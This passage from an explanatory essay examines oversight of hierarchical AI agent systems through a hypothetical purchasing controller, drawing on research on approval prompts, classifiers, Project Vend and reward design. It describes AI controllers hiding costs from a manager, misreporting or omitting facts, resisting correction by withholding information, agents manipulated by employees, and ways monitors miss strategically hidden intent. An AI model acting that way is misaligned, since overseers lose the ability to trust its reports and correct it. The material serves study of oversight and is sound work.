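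A local agent can also report accurately on the wrong thing. When GPT-5, acting as controller, was asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, it told its local agent to find the release date of a song with that title. The agent correctly answered 2015. The answer contained no sign of the controller's mistake, and checking the agent's honesty would not have caught it.

Short reports also give the controller little reason to accept a correct answer. One controller misremembered a novel's publication year as 2022 and so overruled the correct answer, 2016. Open disagreement with correct answers was rare, at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. More often, the controller sent out the same task again, which happened after 6.4 per cent of the correct answers on older facts and 8.8 per cent on newer ones.

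The obvious remedy is to tell local agents to report their failures. Stojanovska and colleagues tried this on the growth questions by telling the agents to list every page they could not open. GPT-5's score rose by eight points to 0.51 when delegation was optional and by nine points to 0.44 when it was forced, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got worse, falling from 0.70 to 0.62 and from 0.73 to 0.64. Each test had only 30 questions, and three of the four new scores lie within the original score's 95 per cent confidence interval, so even the improvement is uncertain. Passing the full records up would presumably work better, but it would use up the context that delegation was meant to save.

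All four models date from 2025, and the questions were small and independent of one another. But such questions are easy to delegate, and nobody had given the controllers a goal of their own. If hierarchies lose this much by accident, a manager who finds a gap in a report has little reason to suspect intent, which helps a controller that omits things on purpose.

### Who rewards whom

The controller can give an agent feedback by rejecting its answer and asking for another quote, giving next week's work to a different agent, or rewriting the agent's instructions. During training, feedback is a number that changes how the model behaves. In a strict hierarchy, the manager gives feedback only to the controller, which passes it to the local agents. If she complains on Friday that paper has become expensive, the office-supplies agent receives the complaint only if the controller passes it on, and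 in the controller's words. The data-processing inequality applies in this direction too, so the controller's message can't carry more information about her complaint than the controller received.

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton worked out what happens when each level of a hierarchy rewards only the level directly below it. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. They used a variant called Q-learning, in which the program estimates how well each action will turn out in each situation and updates the estimates with experience. They built a hierarchy of these learners to find a goal in a maze.

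The maze divides into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region at each level. The top manager can give only one command, to search for the goal. A manager in the middle can tell the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search within the present region. The next manager down chooses its own command based partly on the one it received, and so on to the bottom level, where the agent moves one square. Once the agent has moved into a different region, control returns to the manager of that level, which rewards the sub-manager below it only if the sub-manager carried out the command. The sub-managers don't understand the commands at first, but they learn what "south" means because, when given that command, they are rewarded only for going south.

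Two rules govern the system. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-manager for obeying, even if the order did not help to satisfy the level above. A sub-manager that disobeys earns nothing, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal. Under "information hiding", a sub-manager does not know what task its manager was given, and the level above the manager does not know how the manager went about it.

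Reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent before the upper levels have worked out which orders to give, and information hiding reduces the number of situations each learner has to consider. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible or misplaced commands. Later it learned much faster, and it showed a similar pattern after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They did little to tune either system and advise caution about the comparison.

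Suppose the wholesaler's controller orders its agents to use only suppliers that deliver on time at least 95 per cent of the time. The office-supplies agent earns its reward if it follows this rule and buys paper at $21.50 a carton. It earns nothing if it buys at $20.00, even though that would save the manager $255 on average, so over time it learns to obey. If the same conflict arises on 100 orders a week and the agents at first follow the rule on half of them, the expected loss is $12,750 a week. Once they learn to follow it every time, the expected loss rises to $25,500, so the manager loses more from the controller's different goal as the agents get better at obeying it.

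Dayan and Hinton provided for bad orders. A manager that gives them fails to satisfy its own superior, which punishes it, so correction passes down from the top until the whole system serves the highest manager's goal. This works in a maze because the goal is a particular square, and the program can register directly whether the agent has reached it. At the wholesaler, correction fails at the level above the controller, because the company scores the controller on punctuality and the 95 per cent rule raises that score. Dayan and Hinton also say that a manager needs to know when a task counts as done and what it actually cost. The wholesaler's manager has asked only for "a reasonable cost", and she learns what the orders cost from the controller's summary.

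Information hiding removes another way to catch the problem. An agent that knew what a late load costs could notice that the 95 per cent rule makes no sense for paper. Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager that knew the higher goal could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They didn't pursue this because, taken to its conclusion, it would require every sub-manager to deal with the whole problem. A less demanding compromise would be to give the agent the $500 figure and let it object but not disobey. However, if the objection goes only to the controller, the manager may never read it.

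One could also drop reward hiding. Dayan and Hinton mention a system by Jameson, also from 1992, that learned to balance a pole with its upper and lower learners receiving the same reward from the outside world. If the wholesaler rewarded the office-supplies agent for low total cost, including the cost of lateness, the agent would no longer be rewarded for following a bad rule. But it would lose rewards whenever it complied with a bad order from the controller, which is the confusion that reward hiding was meant to prevent.

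Today's language-model controllers mostly don't train their subagents, and a subagent that starts with a fresh context retains no feedback from earlier tasks. But a controller can still choose which subagents to keep using. If it keeps those that follow the 95 per cent rule and drops those that question the rule, the team will become more obedient even though no subagent has learned anything.

### People at several levels

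If the weak link is the one between the controller and the manager, the wholesaler could also put people at other points in the hierarchy. Critch and Krueger (2020) propose two lines of research on this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, and they cite Dayan and Hinton among the existing work on hierarchies. They are concerned with AI systems powerful enough to threaten human survival, but their proposals apply equally well to buying paper.

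The first proposal, "interpretable hierarchical reporting", would use AI systems as middle managers that write intelligible reports for people or for other AI systems. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive who meets a few managers, reads their summaries and makes a limited number of decisions herself. She can also ask for more detail, including about reports from further down. Being able to ask about those lower-level reports matters most here, because a person who can question only the central controller gets only the information it selects.

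Hierarchy is appealing because the number of agents supervised grows exponentially with depth. If every supervisor oversees five others, one level reaches five agents and three levels reach 125. But supervisors at each level also rewrite the reports they pass up. If half of the mentions of a problem survive each rewriting, as in the overpayment example, only an eighth remain after three. Deeper hierarchies therefore cover more agents but provide less information about each, unless someone can check the lower levels directly.

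The reports must also be true, and Critch and Krueger admit that nobody knows how to ensure this. They suggest first letting the agents learn which features of their work to report, then using human feedback and automatic language checks to make the reports readable. A system trained this way might produce what they call "rationalizations", explanations that sound right but don't reflect what happened. They also warn that developers trying to make communication between machines readable may accidentally deceive people if they optimise too hard for people's satisfaction with the messages.

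In the companion proposal, "hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning", lower systems send questions upwards when they are unsure, and people answer them either only at the top or at all or most levels. Critch and Krueger prefer having people at most levels. They compare this to California's requirement that charities with revenue of at least $2 million a year have an independent accountant audit their finances. The state could not examine every charity itself, so the auditing firms act as intermediate representatives for taxpayers.

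At the wholesaler, this might mean four human buyers, each responsible for five agents and 250 orders a week. A buyer who sees both paper quotes is closer to the record than the manager and can tell that the agent chose the more expensive one. She also needs to report directly to the manager, because if she reports only to the controller, her finding has to share the same 300 words with everything else.

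Dividing the checks among four buyers does not reduce the total work. If they check every order at three minutes each, each buyer spends 12.5 hours a week, which adds up to the same 50 hours the manager could not spare. To save time, they have to check fewer orders. If each buyer reads one order in ten, the total falls to five hours, but the agents must then learn to act well on the other nine with hardly any guidance. Critch and Krueger call for techniques that would let an AI system take many actions on such sparse feedback, and they regard this as only one part of an unsolved problem. They report no experiment with either proposal.

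Having people at several levels would also make it easier to hold someone responsible, because laws and company rules already deal with chains of human superiors. Critch and Krueger explicitly count being able to punish a person as part of the benefit. They expect the people concerned to find this daunting but think it could be worth it when the stakes are high enough. They also see advantages in preserving jobs and skills.

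Human oversight depends on people being willing to look for rare disasters and speak up about them, and on the organisation keeping enough of those people. An organisation may prefer to do without them because they slow the system down, or to avoid accountability. Critch and Krueger warn that research on better hierarchies would then mostly make the systems more capable and do little for safety.

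## Who approves an action, and who answers for it

On Monday the office-supplies agent sent the controller two quotes and asked for permission to order, and the controller approved the more expensive one. An approval is a decision required before an action, and the wholesaler doesn't have to leave it to the controller. The manager could approve each order herself, or approve a weekly plan and let the agents carry it out. She could also give the decision to a fixed rule or a classifier, a model that sorts requests into "allow" and "block". Here is how the four arrangements might compare, using invented but plausible hours.

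| Who approves | What the approver receives | Manager's time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, order by order | One request at a time | 33 hours a week | She stops reading the requests |
| The manager, once a week | A list of intended steps, before any quotes arrive | Half an hour a week | The costly choice comes after the plan |
| The controller | The local agents' requests | None | It approves whatever suits its own goal |
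| A rule or classifier | Whatever its designer passes on to it | A few hours to set up | The order satisfies the rule but not the manager |

### Approving each action

The manager might take two minutes to approve an order from a prepared request, and three to check it against the full record. Approving 1,000 orders a week from prepared requests would take her 33 hours and 20 minutes. Approving only the 100 largest would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

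The controller may lose her money on orders that are not among the largest. Suppose again that 100 orders a week resemble the printer-paper order and lose $255 each on average. If they are spread evenly across order sizes, ten of them are among the 100 largest, and she can save at most $2,550 of the $25,500. A controller could also try to avoid her review by splitting the 200 cartons into two orders of 100.

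She also needs to see what is wrong with an order. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, where the user who clicks "yes" authorises whatever code the script contains. The wholesaler's equivalent would be "Buy 200 cartons at $21.50?" without the other quote, so the manager could not tell from the request that anything was wrong.

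In practice, people approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97 per cent, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put it at 93 per cent. Most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

A better test is to plant a bad request. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers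 caught only six that it missed.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and developers may check commands more carefully when their own work could be deleted. Still, a real reviewer would have to be several times as attentive to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

Many users switch approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Even new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts user review as a contributing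 factor in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them, the actions had been approved automatically.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to do much to prevent careless approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them, but a survey of volunteers can't establish whether that is the explanation. They also found that the autonomy developers allow their agents varies more between developers than between kinds of work, so a company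 that relies on its staff's approvals gets uneven protection.

A habit of approving can also mislead the system's designers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. If the manager approves 20 fast suppliers late on a Friday, the controller shouldn't conclude that she prefers fast suppliers. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. With only a "no" button, a manager who turns down the $21.50 quote can't show whether she means "not this supplier" or "stop paying for speed".

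### Approving a plan

Claude Code has a "plan mode" in which the agent may read but not edit files until the user accepts its plan. Anthropic recommends that organisations log the plan, its revisions and who accepted it, and send riskier plans to a senior engineer.

People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Part of the gap must arise because a plan gives users more to disagree with, and a rejection may only mean that they would rather do things in a different order. But users also get more information from a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that products show the most information for file edits and plans, and the least for approvals of single commands, which are far more common.

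Approving a plan in advance doesn't catch bad choices made while carrying it out. On Monday morning the plan for office supplies might be "collect quotes for 200 cartons, compare them, order by Tuesday". The controller could follow that plan exactly, with the manager's approval, and still pay $300 too much. To catch this, she would have to approve again after the quotes arrive. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred such intermediate checks to the usual confirmation at the end of a task, although this preference doesn't show that the checks catch more errors. A second check also adds back some of the manager's work. If she takes a minute to compare the quotes for one order, she can do 100 orders in an hour and 40 minutes, but all 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours.

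An approved plan can also go out of date. If an agent finds its chosen supplier out of stock, it has to either ask the manager again or do something the manager never approved. Anthropic suggests measuring how often the finished work still matches the approved plan, presumably because the two often differ.

### Formal and real authority

All these arrangements leave the manager the right to refuse an order, but that right may give her little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has formal authority but lacks the information to use it will usually accept what her subordinate proposes.

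In their model, a principal and an agent choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some projects are so bad that a party who can't tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick at random. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent independently learns this with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she agrees, because on average that is still better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

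So the agent in effect decides in (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose the manager is informed about one order in ten, which is about what she can manage by reviewing 100 a week, and the controller about nine in ten. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9:

| Who is informed | Probability | Whose choice prevails |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | E = 0.10 | Hers |
| Only the controller | (1 − E)e = 0.81 | The controller's |
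| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 0.09 | No order |

The controller has real authority over 81 per cent of decisions, although the manager formally makes all of them. If she gave it formal authority as well, it would decide whenever it was informed, or 90 per cent of the time. At this level of attention, her right to refuse reduces the controller's share of decisions by only nine percentage points. E = 0.1 isn't especially pessimistic, since Anthropic's testers had an E of about 0.14 on average and about 0.05 late in a session, if spotting a planted command counts as being informed.

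The model also explains why a sensible person might approve nearly everything. Let B be what the manager gains from her favourite option, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the controller's favourite. Her expected gain, leaving aside the cost of her time, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With α = 0.9 this is about 0.83B. If she refused every order she hadn't checked herself, she would gain only 0.1B, so she is right to approve orders she doesn't understand. If α is really 0.5, her gain falls to about 0.51B, which is still better than refusing. She would want to know that α had fallen, because she might then replace the controller or check more orders. But she can't find this out by approving orders, since she learns about α only from the cases she investigates.

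Aghion and Tirole give another reason to leave a subordinate with real authority. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so closer supervision may lead to worse proposals. They argue that a firm can benefit from overloading its managers, who then interfere less. This argument is weaker for software, because a controller won't stop collecting quotes after the manager rejects the last three unless it was trained to. The main reason to let the controller decide is that the manager's time is limited.

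### When the controller approves for its agents

If the controller handles approvals, the manager no longer has to. The controller has read more than she has and can answer requests at any hour. But an approver should be able and willing to say no, and current products don't always require the controller even to look at the request.

In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, a developer can have a team member plan its work and request the lead agent's approval before changing anything. In early 2026 the lead apparently did review these plans. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes a team member that can only read files until the lead approves its approach. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, however, the software grants approval on the lead's behalf as soon as the team member asks, and the lead doesn't review the plan. A log entry that reads "plan approved" would therefore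 show that a plan existed, but not whether it was any good.

The same documentation is stricter about actions. When a team member tries to run a command that needs permission, the prompt appears in the lead's session, but the person has to answer it. One agent can't consent on the person's behalf, and an agent that has been refused permission may not get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most prompts, the classifier treats an agent's claim that "the user already approved this" as unverified. In effect, Anthropic lets a lead agent organise the work but not stand in for the user. That division of labour seems right to me, though it leaves the work of approving actions to the person or the classifier.

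### The manager agent in Project Vend

Anthropic has tested an AI manager with approval powers in a small real business. In Project Vend, a version of Claude called Claudius runs snack shops in the company's offices. Working alone in the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got a boss, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash.

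Cash could set Claudius numerical targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. In one message, Cash announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50 per cent. Anthropic kept purchasing decisions for people. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it always had to check with a human before buying anything.

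After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

A discount gives up part of the revenue from a sale, while a refund or store credit gives up all of it, as Anthropic points out. On a $20 item, one full refund costs the shop as much as five 20 per cent discounts. Anthropic gives no dollar totals for the discounts and refunds, so the net effect is unknown. But anyone who judged Cash only by the number of discounts would have thought it much stricter than it was. The wholesaler makes the same mistake when it scores its controller only on punctuality.

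Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. This problem affects any second overseer built from the model it oversees. The onion contract fits this explanation. An employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Cash called the price lock "brilliant". They dropped the idea only when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Anthropic also suspects that the models' training to be helpful led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius was asking for permission to be generous from an agent that was also inclined to be generous.

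Cash's position as CEO was also insecure. During a vote on the CEO's name, a staff member named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had become CEO, and the people running the project had to restore Cash. An approval system depends on the agents knowing who may approve actions, and a few chat messages confused Claudius about this.

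The shops started making money, but Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison. Besides adding a manager, it moved to newer models, changed the instructions, gave Claudius better tools and opened new locations, and the phases were not clearly separated. Employees had also begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and says the shops may have made money despite the manager. Separating these causes would require running the same shop without a manager, with a manager on the same model and with a manager on a different one.

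### Rules and classifiers

A rule applies the same standard to the thousandth order as to the first. The manager could let orders under $1,000 from approved suppliers go through and hold the rest for her approval. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that much of a person's oversight should take place before the agent acts. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns is too coarse and often comes too late. They say the person should instead write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspect what happened and revise the rules.

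Baum and colleagues report no experiment, and one related result is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either other method. One simulated day gives people little chance to revise a policy after seeing it fail, and revision is central to Baum and colleagues' proposal. Even so, the study suggests that first drafts of policies are poor, including the manager's "a reasonable cost".

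With classifiers, no one has to foresee every case. Claude Code's auto mode lets harmless actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. For the rest, a quick first pass decides whether to allow or block an action, and a slower second pass, which uses written reasoning, reviews only the actions the first would block. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. They missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

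In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. It presents the classifier as an improvement on skipping approval altogether, or on clicking through prompts as a typical user does.

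OpenAI's version for Codex is called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how Auto-review reduces interruptions, using 10,000 actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

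The two companies disagree about what the approver should receive. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for developers, describes a reviewer that also gets relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. In the printer paper case, the quotes come back as tool results, so a classifier like Anthropic's would never receive the cheaper one. A reviewer like OpenAI's might receive it, but that reviewer checks for leaked secrets, weakened security and irreversible damage, not for a $300 overpayment.

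Anthropic points out that, in a hierarchy, a subagent receives the controller's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so everything the controller asks for looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handover, where it can still compare the task with the user's own words and block it. The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, but by then it can only attach a warning. If the wholesaler's controller handed down its 95 per cent punctuality rule, the check at the handover would be the only chance to notice that the manager never asked for it. The classifier would probably let the rule through, since nothing about it looks dangerous.

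Trębacz and colleagues state explicitly that Auto-review is no defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. Most of the wholesaler's losses would arise in the second way, from ordinary orders well within the controller's permissions.

### Who answers for the harm

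The wholesaler bears the $255 loss on the paper, unless its contract with the company that supplied the controller provides otherwise. Liability law becomes relevant when an agent harms someone else. Suppose the office-supplies agent, told to get faster delivery, forwards one supplier's confidential price list to a competing supplier. The first supplier loses a customer worth $90,000 and sues.

Gabison and Xian go through the possible claims, mainly under US law. One is negligent selection, which would apply if the wholesaler failed to take reasonable care in choosing the agent, for example by using the controller without testing how it handles confidential information. Because the controller, not the manager, chose the local agent, they expect a court to treat that choice as a matter of negligent supervision, the failure to take reasonable care in monitoring and controlling an agent. How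 much supervision is reasonable depends on the possible harm, so they would expect more for an agent that orders building materials for a public library than for one that books a holiday.

Approval records could be evidence of either careful or careless supervision. A log of 1,000 approvals may suggest diligence, but if the timestamps show two seconds for each, the supplier's lawyers will use it to argue that nobody properly reviewed the actions.

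Under vicarious liability, the wholesaler may have to pay even if it was careful. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, which for a purchasing agent clearly includes collecting quotes. Whether the doctrine applies depends on how much control the principal exercises, and it does not normally cover independent contractors. Gabison and Xian think it may suit increasingly autonomous agents better than product liability does, but they are analyzing how existing law could apply, not describing settled law.

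In human organizations, the law of subagency covers the middle of the chain. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the wholesaler hired a purchasing firm and the firm brought in a freelance buyer who leaked the price list, the wholesaler might have to compensate the supplier, but it could then seek to recover the money from the purchasing firm.

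This recourse disappears if an AI controller replaces the purchasing firm, because a controller owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and Gabison and Xian note that attempts to treat an AI system as a separate legal entity have failed so far. So the responsibility that subagency law places on the middle layer has to fall on a company, either the wholesaler or a firm that supplied the software.

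Which company pays for harm affects which agents improve. Gabison and Xian argue that putting liability only on the controller gives no incentive to improve the local agents. If one firm supplies the controller and another the office-supplies agent, and only the first pays, the second saves nothing by making its agent more careful with price lists. The first firm could demand compensation in its contract or switch to a better supplier, but only if it can show which agent caused the leak. Conversely, if only the second firm paid, nobody would have a financial reason to fix a controller that pushes its agents to work fast regardless of the consequences.

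When a court can't separate the causes, it may apply joint and several liability, under which each responsible party owes the full amount. The supplier could then collect all $90,000 from the wholesaler, which would have to recover the other firms' shares itself. This protects the supplier well and gives the wholesaler a reason to agree on each firm's share by contract beforehand and to keep records of which agent did what.

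Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about moral responsibility. They argue that the principal must answer for what her agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she could take precautions before it acted. They use "answer" to mean explain and justify, not pay damages or accept blame. The manager can't excuse herself by saying that the controller in effect made 81 per cent of the decisions, because she chose how much of her attention the arrangement would need.

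### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Approval prompts that people accept 97 per cent of the time, often without reading them, would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

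The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list, so the wholesaler's controller would probably remain outside Article 14 even after those dates.

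For hierarchies that do fall under it, the open question is what counts as oversight when nobody can review each action. According to Baum and colleagues, rules set in advance, conditions for stopping and later inspection arguably satisfy the article. If regulators agree, a company could comply without a person approving any individual action, and the effectiveness of its oversight would depend heavily on whether the later inspection uses records that the controller didn't write.

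## How a controller's goals come to differ from its principal's

The wholesaler's controller prefers fast suppliers because the wholesaler scores it on punctuality. Nobody intended this preference, and the controller didn't need a hidden goal to develop it. A controller's goals can also diverge from its principal's because of training, outsiders who want something from it, or events during a long task. The cause matters to the manager because better instructions will fix only some of these problems.

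### Instructions that leave things out

A reward function is a rule that scores an AI agent's actions so that training can favour behaviour with high scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare it with a contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

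Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to the on-time score. Whoever chose it may not have thought about prices, or may have decided that working out the cost of lateness for 20 product groups was too much trouble. Some things are hard to put in any score because nobody can verify them, such as whether a supplier would help out in a shortage. The wholesaler may also have planned to start with a rough score and improve it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward rather than a complete one.

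Suppose the wholesaler told the controller to minimise the price plus a penalty for a late load. If the penalty were $500, the true cost of a late load, the controller would choose the cheaper paper. A score that counts only punctuality acts like an infinite penalty.

Even with a penalty of exactly $500, the score leaves things out. Suppose a third supplier charges $19.00 a carton and is on time 90 per cent of the time. Its expected cost is $3,850, which beats the $4,050 of the cheaper supplier in the original example. But if its paper jams the printers and wastes $400 of staff time, the true cost is $4,250. A controller using the improved score would pick the worse of these two suppliers because the score doesn't include the cost of jams.

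One remedy is to reward measurable tasks less. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that this can be better when an agent has several tasks and only some can be measured. Their example is a teacher on a fixed salary, who has less reason to neglect creative problem-solving than one paid by test scores. The wholesaler could similarly stop giving credit for punctuality above 90 per cent. The controller would then gain nothing by paying extra for speed beyond that point, although it would have no reason to save money either.

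The opposite remedy is to reward the agent for everything the principal cares about, which economists describe as selling the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might share in the rewards for the network's size, advertising revenue and reputation. The wholesaler could similarly score its controller on the company's profit, which lateness, prices and jammed printers all affect. But $255 on one order would be hard to detect among everything else that changes profit in a week, so the controller would get very little guidance on which choices were mistakes.

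People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a human worker with the same written terms will walk around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Adding the rule "break nothing" to the robot's reward doesn't replace these unwritten terms, because the vase may not matter if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution must let an AI system draw on norms outside its own reward.

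The robot in the 2018 example had only its reward to guide it. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about purchasing, and it can probably explain that a buyer shouldn't spend $300 to avoid an expected lateness cost of $45. Today's controller may therefore well be able to identify the unwritten term, but that is not enough to make it follow the term if its training, or the score in its instructions, favours ignoring it.

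Employees arrive with their own interests, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that conflict still starts once the AI's reward is fixed and differs from what people want. Each side then does well by its own standard at the other's expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic", and this describes the purchasing controller even if it never plans to deceive anyone. A "strongly strategic" system would also resist correction, for example by withholding information that might lead people to rewrite its reward. The controller would be strongly strategic if it kept quiet about the $30,000 it spent on speed because it expected the manager to change the score.

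### Training on a measure of success

Many controllers are general-purpose models that a developer has instructed to delegate. Some developers now also train a model specifically to direct others, and the reward used in that training is a second possible source of a wrong goal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the most openly documented industrial case of such training. The survey uses Codex and Claude Code only as evidence of how commercial products delegate, because it found no comparable disclosure about how their controllers learned to delegate.

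According to Kimi's launch post, K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 tool calls. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* puts the limits for its successor, K2.6, at 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes a method that trains only the controller, whereas Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding taught the lower levels to obey. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats whatever they return as part of the environment. The Kimi Team kept the subagents fixed because the final answer can be right even if some of them did poorly, or wrong even if some did well, which makes it hard to know which to reward.

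The controller's reward for giving solution y to task x is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The first term rewards the controller for starting subagents, the second rewards it for subtasks that get finished, and the last measures how good the solution is. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the first two terms, which are meant to prevent two unwanted strategies. In "serial collapse", the controller does everything itself. In "spurious parallelism", it starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, to collect the reward for starting them.

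A hypothetical example shows how each term creates or removes a bad incentive. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a controller early in training chooses among three strategies.

| Strategy | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward from r_perf only | With r_parallel added | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Start many pointless subagents | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
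| Split the task sensibly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

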